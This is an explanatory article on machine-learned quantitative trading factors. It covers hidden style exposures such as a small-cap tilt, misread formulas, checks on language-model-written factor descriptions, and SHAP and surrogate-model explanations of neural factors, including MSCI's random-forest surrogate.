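# Machine-learned trading signals: finding out what they are exposed to and limiting the model risk

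## What a learned factor is and how it can carry a bet nobody chose

In quantitative investing, a computer program scores every stock in a market on each date, and a fund buys the stocks with high scores and avoids, or bets against, those with low scores. Practitioners call the rule that produces the scores a factor, a signal or an alpha. For decades people wrote these rules, starting from a hypothesis such as "companies that are cheap relative to their earnings do better than expensive ones". A learned factor is a rule that a machine finds by searching past data for scores that predict which stocks will do better than others.

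The search often scores rules on little besides how well they predict. If small companies happened to beat large ones during the years in the data, a rule that leans toward small companies will look good, even if nobody wanted that bet. Investors call such a lean a style exposure, the degree to which a score or a portfolio favors a known characteristic, such as small size, recent gains (momentum), large price swings (volatility) or ease of trading (liquidity). A manager who receives a learned factor may not know about the bet, which would be obvious in a hand-written rule like "buy small companies". This is one source of model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a model that is wrong or misunderstood.

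### From data to a position

A company's daily trading record contains its opening, high, low and closing share prices and the number of shares traded. Suppose a search has returned this rule for scoring a company: subtract the day's low from its high, divide by the closing price, and average the result over the last 20 trading days. An invented company, Alder, scores 5.5%.

*Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a factor as a function from the recent history of a single stock to a single number. This number, or score, means little until the manager compares it with the other stocks' scores on the same date. The set of stocks being compared is called the cross-section. The example here uses five invented stocks. Market value is the share price times the number of shares.

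| Stock | Market value | Score | Score minus average | Position | Return over next 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $0.4 billion | 5.5% | +2.5 | +$50 | +4% |
| Birch | $0.9 billion | 4.5% | +1.5 | +$50 | +1% |
| Cedar | $6 billion | 2.5% | −0.5 | $0 | +2% |
| Dogwood | $40 billion | 1.5% | −1.5 | −$50 | −1% |
| Elm | $210 billion | 1.0% | −2.0 | −$50 | −1% |

The fund holds a long-short portfolio. It buys $50 of each of the two top-scoring stocks (the long side) and sells short $50 of each of the two lowest-scoring (the short side), which means it borrows the shares, sells them, and buys them back later. Over the next 20 days the long side earns $2.50 and the short side $1.00, before costs. The portfolio is a bet on relative returns, so if all five stocks had fallen by the same percentage, the gains on the short side would have cancelled the losses on the long side.

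To judge the scores themselves, researchers use the information coefficient (IC), the correlation across stocks between today's scores and the returns that follow. With $y_i$ for the score of stock $i$, $r_i$ for its later return, and bars for averages over the cross-section,

$$IC = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

The IC for the five stocks is 0.85, which is far higher than real signals achieve and would mean nothing on a single date with five companies. *FactorBench* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) compared nine automated search methods on five stock markets and found that no family of methods consistently outperformed the others. The combined signals from those methods had average ICs between 0.003 and 0.025 in the final test period. A fund can still profit from ICs this low because it applies the scores repeatedly to hundreds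 of stocks.

With hundreds of stocks, buying the top and shorting the bottom in equal amounts is crude, and funds commonly leave the positions to an optimizer, a program that turns scores into portfolio weights. In the textbook version the optimizer looks for the weights $w$ that maximize

$$s^\top w - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma\, w.$$

Here $s$ holds the scores, rescaled to serve as return forecasts, and $\lambda$ sets how much return the fund will give up to avoid risk. The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from the risk model, which estimates how stocks move together, usually from common factors such as size plus a risk specific to each stock. If stocks moved independently, the solution would be $w_i = s_i/(\lambda\sigma_i^2)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the volatility of stock $i$, so a stock with twice the volatility would get a quarter of the position for the same score. Alder has the top score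 because its price swings widely, but those swings would probably also lead an optimizer to hold less of it than the equal-dollar rule does. A cap on single positions might cut the holding further.

The optimizer may leave a lean toward small companies in the portfolio. If the risk model includes a size factor, the optimizer counts the lean as a risk but still accepts it when the scores are high enough. If the risk model has no size factor, the optimizer doesn't penalize the lean at all.

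### The forms in which a factor arrives

Most of the automated methods produce formulas, like the average-daily-range rule. Eight of the nine that Wang and Ventre tested do. Genetic programming, the oldest approach, starts with a population of candidate formulas, keeps the better predictors, and makes new candidates by altering a piece of one formula or swapping pieces between two. In reinforcement learning, a program builds a formula symbol by symbol and receives a reward at the end, typically based on the IC. Over many attempts, it comes to favor the choices that earned higher rewards. A language-model agent writes down a hypothesis, turns it into a formula, gets the test results and revises. Some searches also restrict which formulas are allowed. Yang and colleagues impose a grammar under which, for instance, an averaging window must be a whole number of days, a formula cannot consist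 of constants alone, and its length is capped. These restrictions keep formulas readable and stop the search from spending time on meaningless ones, but they apply only to a formula's form. The range rule would satisfy restrictions of this kind, and it still buys the two smallest companies in the table.

A factor can also be a program, usually in Python, that takes in a whole table of market data and returns a score for every stock. R&D-Agent, one of the language-model systems in the comparison by Wang and Ventre, writes factors in this form, and 19 of its 107 programs failed to run. Programs can do things that a short formula cannot, such as treating one group of stocks differently from another or filling in missing values, and a bet can enter through a line of code that seems only to tidy the data. Suppose a program uses analysts' earnings forecasts and puts in a zero wherever a forecast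 is missing. Fewer analysts follow small companies, so most of the zeros will fall on them and will raise or lower their scores as a group, depending on how the rest of the program uses a zero.

Neural networks and tree ensembles give the manager no readable rule. A decision tree sorts stocks by a chain of thresholds (is momentum above this level, is the company cheaper than that), and an ensemble combines the outputs of many such trees. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them. Either model has so many thresholds or weights that a person learns almost nothing by reading them one after another. But these models can find patterns that a straight-line fit misses. *How can machine learning advance quantitative asset management?* (Blitz, Hoogteijling and colleagues, 2023) gives the stylized example of dividend yield. Among companies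 that pay a dividend, a higher yield goes with a higher return, but a straight line through all companies comes out flat because many pay none. A tree can separate the two groups on its own.

### Learned factors in live trading

Man Group, a listed hedge-fund company with more than $225 billion under management, has described how it uses such factors. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) reported that the company's quantitative stock unit, Man Numeric, had built a system, called AlphaGPT internally, that generates trading ideas, codes them and tests them on historical data. By then the firm had approved several dozen of the system's signals for live trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. The portfolio manager Ziang Fang described the controls in an AI Street interview, *Inside Man Group's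 AlphaGPT*. The system must give a hypothesis with an economic rationale before the test and may not reverse a signal's direction afterward. Developers inspect the code line by line, and an investment committee decides. FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Antoine Forterre, the company's finance and operations chief, said its agents worked alongside human researchers and searched 40 years of data for predictors.

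In April 2025, about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR Capital Management's flagship multi-strategy fund came from machine learning, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). AQR is a large quantitative firm whose co-founder, Cliff Asness, was long skeptical of the technology. A year later, machine learning was also helping to set the weights of AQR's factors, a job people used to do, according to *How 3 Billionaire Investors Used AI To Double Their Fortunes* (2026), a Forbes article reposted by QOSHE. Numerai, a much smaller hedge fund built around AI, grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in a year, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*.

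So large firms do trade real money on machine-found signals. How much is harder to say, because a count of signals doesn't show how much capital they direct, and these accounts rest largely on what the firms chose to disclose. The accounts also leave out the signals' style exposures. Hedgeweek reported in *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* that Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned in October 2026 of "cognitive surrender", meaning that staff come to depend too heavily on AI output.

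### Inputs, exposures and reasons

The rule uses the high, the low and the close, but not company size. Yet the market-value column of the table shows that the two stocks the fund buys are the two smallest, with an average market value of $0.65 billion, while the two it shorts average $125 billion. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of market value is −0.97, so ranking the stocks from highest to lowest score is very nearly the same as ranking them from smallest to largest.

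Shares in small companies often trade thinly, so an ordinary order can move the price further and widen the gap between the day's high and low. The manager also can't detect the bet on small companies from the IC. Scoring the five stocks by smallness alone, using the logarithm of market value with its sign reversed, would give an IC of 0.86, slightly above the learned factor's 0.85. Separate tests are needed to measure how far real factors depend on small and thinly traded stocks.

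Asking what a factor "does" can mean asking which inputs the model uses, which characteristics its chosen stocks share, or why those stocks should outperform. For the range rule, the formula shows the inputs, which are three prices per day. The chosen stocks share small size and wide price swings, but finding this out takes data on those stocks, including data that the rule does not use. Why they should outperform is still an open question, and neither the formula nor the list of holdings settles it.

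A factor can also use market value as an input and still have no size exposure. For instance, dividing the dollar value of a stock's trading by its market value is a common way to take size out of a measure of trading activity. And the exposures can change while the inputs stay the same. Blitz and colleagues point out that models trained to predict returns one month ahead tend to rely on variables with strong short-term effects, such as short-term reversal (the tendency of recent losers to bounce back), while long-horizon forecasts relate more to slow-moving characteristics such as low volatility. A researcher who changes only the forecast horizon may therefore change the bet. Blitz and colleagues also note that a model with country among its inputs, if trained on a period when US stocks did well, may predict higher returns for stocks simply because they are American. For researchers who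 don't want that bet, they suggest training the model on each stock's return relative to other stocks in the same country or region.

An unchosen bet can also favor very large companies. Steven Edwards asked a language model to pick stocks as 100 investors with different philosophies, then pooled the picks. According to QuantPedia's summary of the paper, *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?* (2026), the pooled portfolio, weighted by market value, returned 29.5% a year. The personas made little difference to the picks. Just 25 of them reproduced 88% of the full group's selection, and the full group's selection overlapped by 92% with what the model picked without a persona. The picks converged on very large technology companies while enthusiasm for AI was lifting their shares, and the summary attributes the outperformance to that. An adjustment for standard risk factors and momentum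 left 9.65 percentage points of the yearly return unexplained. If the summary is right about the cause, the adjustment missed the bet, presumably because none of its factors captured it.

The manager of the five-stock portfolio needs to know the reason for the gain because it affects what happens next. Investors may demand extra return for holding shares that are hard to sell. The gain might then persist, but it would shrink as the fund grew and its own orders began to move prices. Or the wide ranges may mark stocks that other investors have just sold in a panic, in which case the gain would come from a quick rebound and fade within days or weeks. Or small companies may simply have had a good month. If they then fall 6% while large companies rise 1%, the portfolio loses $7, twice what it made.

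## Putting a formula or program into plain language and checking the description

When a factor is a formula, the manager can start by reading it, before looking at any holdings. The manager splits the formula into its smallest parts, writes down what each part measures, and then writes one sentence describing which stocks get the highest scores. In the average-daily-range rule, the parts measure how far the price moves in a day, as a percentage and smoothed over 20 days, so the highest scores go to stocks whose prices swing most within the day. This description can be wrong even if the manager understood every part, so the last step is to compute real scores on several dates and check whether the top stocks fit it.

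### A short formula that invites a wrong reading

Consider the score

$$s = -R \times V,$$

where $R$ is a stock's rank by five-day return and $V$ its rank by dollar volume, the value of the shares traded. Both ranks run from 0 for the lowest stock in the cross-section to 1 for the highest. Recent losers have a low $R$, and heavily traded stocks have a high $V$. The minus sign seems to belong to the return, so it is easy to read the formula as "buy losers that trade heavily". A rebound after heavy selling is a familiar idea, too.

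An example with two stocks refutes this reading. A heavily traded loser with ranks 0.1 and 0.9 scores −0.09. A quiet winner with ranks 0.9 and 0.05 scores −0.045, which is higher, so the fund would buy it first.

The minus sign makes every score zero or negative, and multiplying by a larger $V$ pushes the score further below zero. The derivative $\partial s/\partial V = -R$ is never positive, so more trading can't raise a stock's score. An even quicker way to see the mistake is to swap $R$ and $V$. The formula stays the same, so it favors thin trading exactly as strongly as it favors losers, and any description that calls for one rank to be low and the other high is wrong.

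The size of the lean follows from a short calculation. Suppose the two ranks are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top tenth of stocks are those with the smallest product $RV$. The share of stocks with a product of at most $c$ is

$$P(RV \le c) = \int_0^1 \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{v}\right) dv = c - c\ln c,$$

and this equals 0.1 when $c \approx 0.0205$. The average dollar-volume rank among those stocks is

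$$\frac{1}{0.1}\int_0^1 v\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{v}\right) dv = \frac{c - c^2/2}{0.1} \approx 0.20,$$

against 0.50 for the whole market. Only about 14% of the top tenth trade more than the median stock. At the other end, the tenth with the lowest scores has an average rank of 0.85 on both measures. An accurate sentence would be: the score is high for stocks that have fallen or that hardly trade, highest for those that have done both, and lowest for winners that trade heavily.

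How to repair the formula depends on what its author wanted. Replacing $-R$ with $1-R$ multiplies volume by a large positive number for losers, so the top scores go to heavily traded losers. But this version also bets on volume, in the opposite direction from the original formula. Subtracting 0.5 from the return rank before multiplying avoids this bet in a long-short portfolio, because higher volume then raises the scores of losers and lowers the scores of winners.

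| Formula | Heavily traded loser (0.1, 0.9) | Quiet winner (0.9, 0.05) | Top tenth: average return rank, volume rank | Bottom tenth: average return rank, volume rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-R \times V$ | −0.09 | −0.045 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| $(1-R) \times V$ | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| $(0.5-R) \times V$ | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.11, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.79 |

In the last row, both sides of the portfolio hold heavily traded stocks, so the tilt toward them cancels out. A fund that only buys would still have that tilt. The table's figures also come from algebra that treats the ranks as independent, but real ranks are not, because big price moves in either direction tend to come with heavy trading. The manager still has to compute the real figures.

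### Descriptions written by language models

Automated searches can produce formulas faster than people can read them, and many newer systems also have a language model write the description. *AlphaLogics* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this job among three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first breaks the formula into components and states their mathematical meaning; its instructions forbid any financial interpretation. The second must keep that meaning unchanged and add what each component might reveal about investors' behavior. The third drops the formula and writes a general statement of "market logic", with a condition and a predicted direction for returns. This separation is sensible because a person can check the mathematics without first accepting the financial interpretation.

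The system's own example shows how an error can still get in. The formula is minus the ten-day correlation between a stock's rank by opening price and its rank by trading volume, so the score is highest when price and volume have moved in opposite directions. According to the third agent's text, price moves without support from volume tend to reverse, and the expected return is negative. A fund that bought the stocks with the highest scores would therefore be buying the ones that should do badly according to its own explanation. AlphaLogics does allow factors that work in reverse, and its rules for a similar piece of logic favor formulas with a negative IC. But somebody then has to flip the score before trading on it, which the description doesn't mention. The text also covers only half of the formula's behavior. A price that falls on rising volume gets the same high score as a price that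 rises on shrinking volume, but traders would normally call the fall a well-supported move.

Weng and colleagues tested the descriptions by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rebuild formulas from the explanations alone. They counted a rebuilt formula as equivalent if its stock rankings and its movements over time matched the original in more than 90% of cases. Across four public libraries of factors, between 94.9% and 100% of the formulas rebuilt from mathematical explanations were equivalent, as were between 92.7% and 98.8% of those rebuilt from financial explanations. These rates are high, but the libraries are public, so many of the formulas may have been in the model's training data. The second agent's output also includes the mathematical meaning with the financial one, and if the rebuilding model was given both, the financial test was easier than it appears.

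More importantly, a description can pass this test and still mislead. "Multiply the return rank by the dollar-volume rank and change the sign" is enough to rebuild the rank product exactly, but most readers would still guess wrong about which stocks it picks. The third agent's market logic is the part a manager would read, and the paper acknowledges that there is no direct ground truth for it.

*AlphaAgent* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) goes the other way and has a language model write a hypothesis first, then a description of a factor, then the formula. A further check scores, from 0 to 1, how well the description implements the hypothesis and, separately, how well the formula matches the description. In the paper's example, a factor that claims to capture liquidity but contains no volume, bid-ask spread or market depth gets a low score for matching its description. This check would catch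 a missing input, but the rank product isn't missing any. Its description, "losers that trade heavily", mentions returns and volume, and the formula contains both. To catch its error, the model would also have to work out the formula's direction.

It is unknown how much the consistency check helps. With all of AlphaAgent's constraints on, 29% of the generated factors cleared a set return threshold, compared with 16% without them, but the experiment switched off the consistency check together with the penalties for complexity and for similarity to known factors. The penalty formula also has a sign problem. Tang and colleagues want the penalty to be low, but the printed equation adds the consistency scores to it, so better agreement would make a factor look worse. This is presumably a mistake in the paper and not in the code, but it is the same sort of mistake as the one in the rank product,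 and someone who read only the surrounding prose would not suspect it.

In *AlphaRLM* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives the title and abstract of a finance paper and writes its reasoning, a formula and a financial interpretation. Training rewards only the formula, not the correctness of the interpretation. The name of one published example, "Quantile-Clipped Trading Activity per Price Movement", shows why that matters. The formula takes the number of shares traded that day, trims extreme values, and divides by the absolute change in the closing price. If two stocks each trade $10 million in a day and move by 1%, but one is priced at $2 and the other at $200, their scores are very different. The $2 stock trades 5 million shares and moves 2 cents, for a score of 250 million. The $200 stock trades 50,000 shares and moves $2, for a score of 25,000. The name fits the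 calculation, but a reader couldn't tell from it that, with ordinary share prices as inputs, the score mostly sorts stocks by how low their price is.

A second example, "Downside Price-Change Variance with Dispersion Scaling", has the opposite fault. It divides a variance, measured in squared dollars, by a standard deviation in dollars, so the result is still in dollars and grows with the share price. If two stocks have identical percentage moves, the one that costs 100 times as much gets 100 times the score. The formula's IC is also negative, at −0.0093, so high scores went with slightly lower returns.

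*AlphaPilot* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses loose labels. It describes several of the strongest formulas from its language-model agent as interpretable "liquidity-driven reversal signals". One of them is minus the rank of closing price divided by volume. This formula contains only the latest price, so it can't distinguish a recent loser from a recent winner, and a stock that has doubled in a week could get the highest score. Another of the formulas measures the ten-day change in volume and contains no price.

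### How well models judge a factor's logic

A language model that could reliably tell sensible formulas from senseless ones could at least screen the output of a search. In *AlphaEval*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) included such a judgment among five measures of factor quality. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the soundness of each formula's financial logic from 50 to 100 and briefly explain the score. The prompt encouraged large differences between scores. They then averaged the scores for each search method and, for comparison, for random formulas.

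| Source of the formulas | Chinese stocks | US stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random formulas | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Genetic methods | 63.0–64.0 | 64.0–66.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.0–62.0 | 58.0–61.0 |
| Generative neural network | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Language-model agents | 69.0–70.0 | 70.0–71.5 |

Random formulas got higher marks than some of the formulas from deliberate searches. In the US data, they beat both reinforcement-learning methods and the generative network. Either those searches produce formulas with no more logic than random ones, or the judge misses the logic that is there, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Only the language-model agents' formulas scored clearly higher than the rest, but Ding and colleagues ran those agents on GPT-4o, the same model as the judge. The agents' formulas may deserve the higher marks because they started from financial ideas, but the judge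 may also favor formulas like those it would write.

Ding and colleagues compared the judge with human experts and found consistently high agreement. They used NDCG, which measures how well one ranking reproduces another and gives extra weight to the top places. But NDCG can be high even for a shuffled list if most of the items deserve similar grades, so it should be reported alongside the value for a random ordering. A portfolio of the formulas with the best logic scores also earned relatively strong returns in Chinese stocks from 2021 to 2024. This is some evidence that the score is informative, though it may only identify formulas that resemble well-known signals. Ding and colleagues also warn that the scores can depend on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

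*AlphaBench* (ICLR machine-learning conference, 2026) tested language models on generating factors, evaluating them and searching for better ones. It found strong potential overall but persistent problems with robustness, search efficiency and practical use. According to *Paper Review*, by Bighead's Algorithm Notes, the models did worst at evaluation. They ranked factors hardly better than chance and judged a signal's direction with near-chance accuracy, and asking them to reason step by step helped little.

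Direction here presumably means whether high scores go with high or low later returns. That depends on the market, so a person who understood a formula perfectly could still get it wrong. A computer can work out exactly which stocks a formula ranks highest, but AlphaEval did not ask its judge, GPT-4o, to name them. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its marks are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. A manager with a newer model can ask it to name the top stocks and compare its answer with the computed scores.

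### Whether formulas are interpretable by nature

Papers in this field often assume that a formula needs no explanation. *Chain-of-Alpha* (Cao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) lists greater interpretability first among the advantages of formulas over neural networks. The assumption is partly justified, because a formula names its inputs and anyone can recompute it by hand for one stock, which is impractical for a network with a million weights.

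The usual objection to machine-generated formulas is that they are too long. *Navigating the Alpha Jungle* notes that genetic programming and reinforcement learning often produce factors that are difficult to interpret, and *A hybrid approach to formulaic alpha discovery with large language model assistance* likewise criticizes reinforcement learning for finding overly complex expressions. Some systems therefore penalize length. AlphaAgent's penalty depends on the number of symbols, free parameters such as window lengths, and different inputs. This surely helps, but people misread even the rank product, which has only two inputs and one multiplication and would pass any reasonable limit on length.

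Nesting also makes a formula hard to describe, because each operator changes what the next one acts on, and the inputs lose their everyday meaning after a few steps. In the AlphaLogics example, price is converted to a rank among other stocks, and that rank is then used in a correlation. The formula's value for a stock can therefore change when other stocks' prices move, even if its own price doesn't. AlphaRLM's third published example multiplies volume per price change by a measure of how prone the price is to extreme values, divided by that measure's recent average. A person can translate every part of such a formula correctly and still not know which stocks it ranks highest.

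It also matters when the explanation was written. In Chain-of-Alpha, a language model repeatedly rewrites each starting formula in response to backtests, which are simulated trades on past data. It tries to strengthen the signal if the IC is low and to steady it if the IC is unstable. The idea behind the first version may therefore not describe the last one. AlphaLogics revises the explanation too. One published sequence begins with the claim that a price rise without rising volume may reverse. After four revisions, the text describes the first drop in volume after a strong uptrend, divergence that builds over consecutive days, and the first falling day on higher volume as the best moment to enter. Each addition makes the explanation more specific, and each was made after the system had received results.

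AlphaPilot's published log covers a single decision date, July 11, 2025. The market description suggested an uptrend, so the agent began with momentum formulas, which bet that recent winners will keep outperforming. When the test results were weak or negative, it moved to reversal and liquidity formulas, and after four rounds it had a pool of 14. The designers intended the agent to adjust to evidence, but a system that can produce a rationale for continuation and then for reversal within one session can produce one for whatever the data show, so the rationale adds no evidence beyond the test result.

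There is evidence that ideas expressed in words help a search. When Weng and colleagues required formulas to follow a written market logic, the IC improved with all three language models they tried, in both Chinese and US stocks. When Huang and colleagues replaced the finance papers with papers on unrelated subjects, yearly excess return on large Chinese stocks fell from 12.1% to 2.1%. Both results are about guiding the search, and they don't show that the explanation attached to a particular formula is correct.

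### Checks that a reader can run

The easiest check is to change one input and hold the others fixed. For a loser with a return rank of 0.1, raising the volume rank from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the rank product's score from −0.01 to −0.09, which rules out the description "losers that trade heavily" without any data. The check is worth repeating from several starting points, because the effect can change sign. In the version with $0.5-R$, more volume raises the score of a loser and lowers the score of a winner.

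A useful variant is to simulate a ten-for-one stock split by dividing a company's past prices by ten, multiplying its share volumes by ten, and recomputing the score. A split doesn't change the business, so in most cases the score shouldn't change either. The score from AlphaRLM's trading-activity formula would rise a hundredfold, and the score from its downside-variance formula would fall to a tenth.

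Programs need the same treatment and more, because a program can run without errors and still not do what its description claims. *ALPHAQT-BENCH* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points to look-ahead bias, where the code uses data from after the date of the score, and to bugs in what the code carries over from one step to the next. Huang and colleagues use a test for look-ahead bias that works on any factor. They compute the scores for a past period, add later data to the input, and compute the scores again. If any of the old scores have changed, they reject the factor. Blanking out one column for a few companies will show how the code handles missing values.

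A manager can also require the description, with a predicted direction, before anyone sees a backtest. Man Group's rule that AlphaGPT may not reverse a signal's direction after the test serves this purpose. In slides from June 2026, Mei (2026) reported how such predictions fared for 270 signals that a language model proposed by combining themes such as profitability and value. On US stocks from 1963 to 2024, 159 were significant in the predicted direction, 103 were too weak to be significant, and 8 pointed the wrong way. Nobody could have identified those 8 without a recorded prediction. However, the model had probably read much of the published research on these themes, so it may have known the answers. The system also uses wrong signs to revise its next proposals, so only the first round consists of blind predictions.

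The most demanding check uses a second reader who has never seen the formula. This reader gets the description and the raw inputs for 500 unnamed stocks on one date, then tries to pick the 50 stocks with the highest scores. Random guessing would get about 5 right. If the description is "losers that trade heavily", the reader might sensibly pick the stocks with the largest $(1-R) \times V$. With independent ranks, about 10.5% of those picks would be in the rank product's true top tenth, which is again about 5 stocks, so the description is no better than random guessing. If the description is instead "stocks that have fallen and hardly trade", and the reader picks the stocks with the smallest sum of the two ranks, about 65% of the picks would be right, or 32 of the 50. A single date is enough to show a difference this large.

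The sheet should show only what the description mentions, so even a perfect result would not reveal an exposure like the average-daily-range rule's bet on small companies. Finding such exposures requires regressions on the stocks' other characteristics.

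## Explaining a factor inside a neural network or tree ensemble

A neural network or tree ensemble has no formula that the manager can put into words. The manager can still change one input and watch the score, but a model with dozens of inputs can respond differently for every stock, and there are too many combinations to check. Analysts therefore summarize the responses by dividing each prediction among the inputs or by building a simpler model that approximates the complex one. The resulting charts are easy to mistake for a measurement of the portfolio's bets.

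### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

The usual method for dividing a prediction is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the model's prediction for one stock and its average prediction. Call the full set of inputs $N$ and their number $n$. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when a program fixes the inputs in $S$ at this stock's values and fills in the rest with values from other stocks. The SHAP value of input $i$ is then

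$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the model's prediction for a stock when input $i$ is revealed, where the stock's inputs are revealed one at a time and the average is taken over every possible order.

Suppose a decision tree predicts next month's return from momentum and volatility. Each is either high or low, and a quarter of all stocks fall into each cell of this table.

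| | Low volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|
| High momentum | +3% | −1% |
| Low momentum | 0% | 0% |

The average prediction is 0.5%, and the prediction for a volatile winner is −1%. If momentum comes first, the prediction goes from 0.5% to 1% (the average of the top row) and then to −1%, so momentum contributes +0.5 points and volatility −2. If volatility comes first, the prediction goes from 0.5% to −0.5% and then to −1%, so volatility contributes −1 and momentum −0.5. Averaging the two orders gives SHAP values of 0 for momentum and −1.5 for volatility, which add to the average prediction of 0.5% to give −1%.

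SHAP values always add up like this, which is a large part of their appeal. But momentum matters for this stock even though its SHAP value is zero. With low momentum, the prediction for the same stock would be 0%, a full point higher. The zero is the average of a half-point gain and a half-point loss.

The calculation also takes much longer as the number of inputs grows. Two inputs have 4 subsets, four have 16, and 23 have more than 8 million. Software usually works from a sample of the orders, or takes shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

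### Why attribution is not exposure

In most markets, the shares of large companies also trade the most. Suppose size is the logarithm of market value and volume is the logarithm of dollar volume, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation across stocks is 0.98. One model scores each stock by doubling its size, and another adds its size and volume. Both models give a score of 3 to a stock with a value of 1.5 on both inputs.

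| | Twice size | Size plus volume |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP share of size and volume | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| Correlation of the score with size | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Correlation of the score with volume | 0.98 | 0.995 |

The two models rank the stocks almost identically, so a fund would hold nearly the same portfolio with either, with the same lean toward large, heavily traded companies. Yet an analyst reading the SHAP charts would report that one factor has nothing to do with trading volume and that the other depends on it for half its score. Training can produce either model because both fit the data about equally well, so a retrained network's attributions may change a lot while its holdings barely move.

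A variant of SHAP fills in the missing inputs using only stocks that resemble this one on the inputs already revealed. Because a stock's volume nearly determines its size, the variant splits the credit between them about 50/50 for both models. This removes the discrepancy, but it gives volume half the credit in a model that doesn't use volume. The standard version instead combines one stock's size with another's volume, so it runs the model on giant companies that barely trade. The training data contain no such companies, so a network's output for them may be close to arbitrary.

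Standard attributions help with stocks that break the usual pattern. If a small company is suddenly in the news, with a size of −1 and a volume of +1, the first model scores it −2 and the second scores it 0. The attributions indicate this difference, but the correlations in the table don't. Attribution describes how the score would change if the inputs diverged, whereas exposure is about which stocks the fund currently holds.

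A characteristic that isn't an input can't receive a SHAP value. For the average-daily-range rule, SHAP would divide all the credit among the high, the low and the close and give none to size, even though the rule ranked the five example stocks exactly from smallest to largest. Conversely, SHAP gives momentum a great deal of credit in a model that favors stocks with either very high or very low momentum, but the model's scores may have no correlation with momentum.

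### MSCI's surrogate for its machine-learning factor

The index provider MSCI offers a machine-learned factor in its risk models for stocks. *Transparency and Insights into Nonlinear Factor Effects Through Market Regimes* (March 2026) describes how the company tried to explain it. The factor combines 18 neural sub-models with lookback periods of two to six years. They use each stock's past specific returns and its exposures to 22 style factors to predict its future specific return, the part of the return that the risk model's common factors leave unexplained. The networks are therefore meant to capture effects that a linear model misses.

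MSCI then built a surrogate model using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees fitted to different parts of the data. Guided by an importance analysis of the original factor, MSCI chose four inputs: momentum, residual volatility (price swings that common factors don't explain), liquidity, and the last month's specific return. The forest has 500 trees with up to eight layers each, so each tree can have 256 end points and the forest 128,000. The forest is also too large to interpret by reading it, but having only four inputs makes SHAP quick to compute.

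Between February 2000 and January 2026, the tenth of stocks with the forest's highest scores beat the lowest tenth by about 6.2% a year. MSCI counted only specific returns, so this figure excludes gains and losses from the stocks' style exposures. MSCI also compared information ratios, a signal's average return divided by the volatility of that return. Over the full period, the original factor had a ratio of 2.3 and the forest 2.0. Over the last five years, the ratios were 1.4 and 0.9.

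For one stock at the end of 2025, high liquidity and high residual volatility lowered the forest's prediction, while below-average momentum raised it. To compare the inputs over time, MSCI averaged the absolute SHAP values across all stocks and scaled the four averages to add up to 100%. Before the early 2010s, momentum and the last month's specific return dominated. More recently, liquidity and residual volatility have become more influential. MSCI suggests a link to the momentum trend in technology stocks, which may have made momentum less important among the nonlinear effects. Because of the scaling, liquidity's share can rise even if only momentum's SHAP values have changed. Volatile stocks also tend to trade heavily, so how much liquidity and residual volatility each gained is less certain than their combined gain.

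Absolute SHAP values also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the forecast, but MSCI showed this in scatter plots of SHAP values against each input. At the end of 2000, the forest gave higher forecasts to stocks with very high or very low momentum. By the end of 2025, it predicted poor specific returns for stocks with high recent specific returns, high residual volatility or high liquidity. A fund that followed those forecasts closely would probably lean toward less volatile and thinly traded shares, which the manager should check on actual holdings.

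All of these results describe the forest. MSCI trained it to predict returns, not to reproduce the network's scores, so the SHAP values explain the network only to the extent that the two models agree. Similar information ratios don't establish agreement, because two funds can earn the same return without owning any of the same stocks. The post's plot of the two factors' monthly returns against each other is better evidence, but the post gives no figure for how closely their scores match. The agreement may be weakest in the last five years, the period that matters most to a manager, because the forest has fallen further behind the network in that time.

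The surrogate forest also has no size input, so its SHAP charts cannot show a small-cap tilt. MSCI's earlier paper *Machine Learning Factors* singled out the interaction between momentum and size as an example of what the company's models had found. If the current networks still use that interaction, the forest leaves it out.

### How to measure fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate reproduces the model it is supposed to explain. To get a surrogate with high fidelity, an analyst trains it on the network's scores. The analyst then compares the two models on dates that played no part in the training. With $y_i$ for the network's score of stock $i$ and $g_i$ for the surrogate's, the basic measure for one date is

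$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

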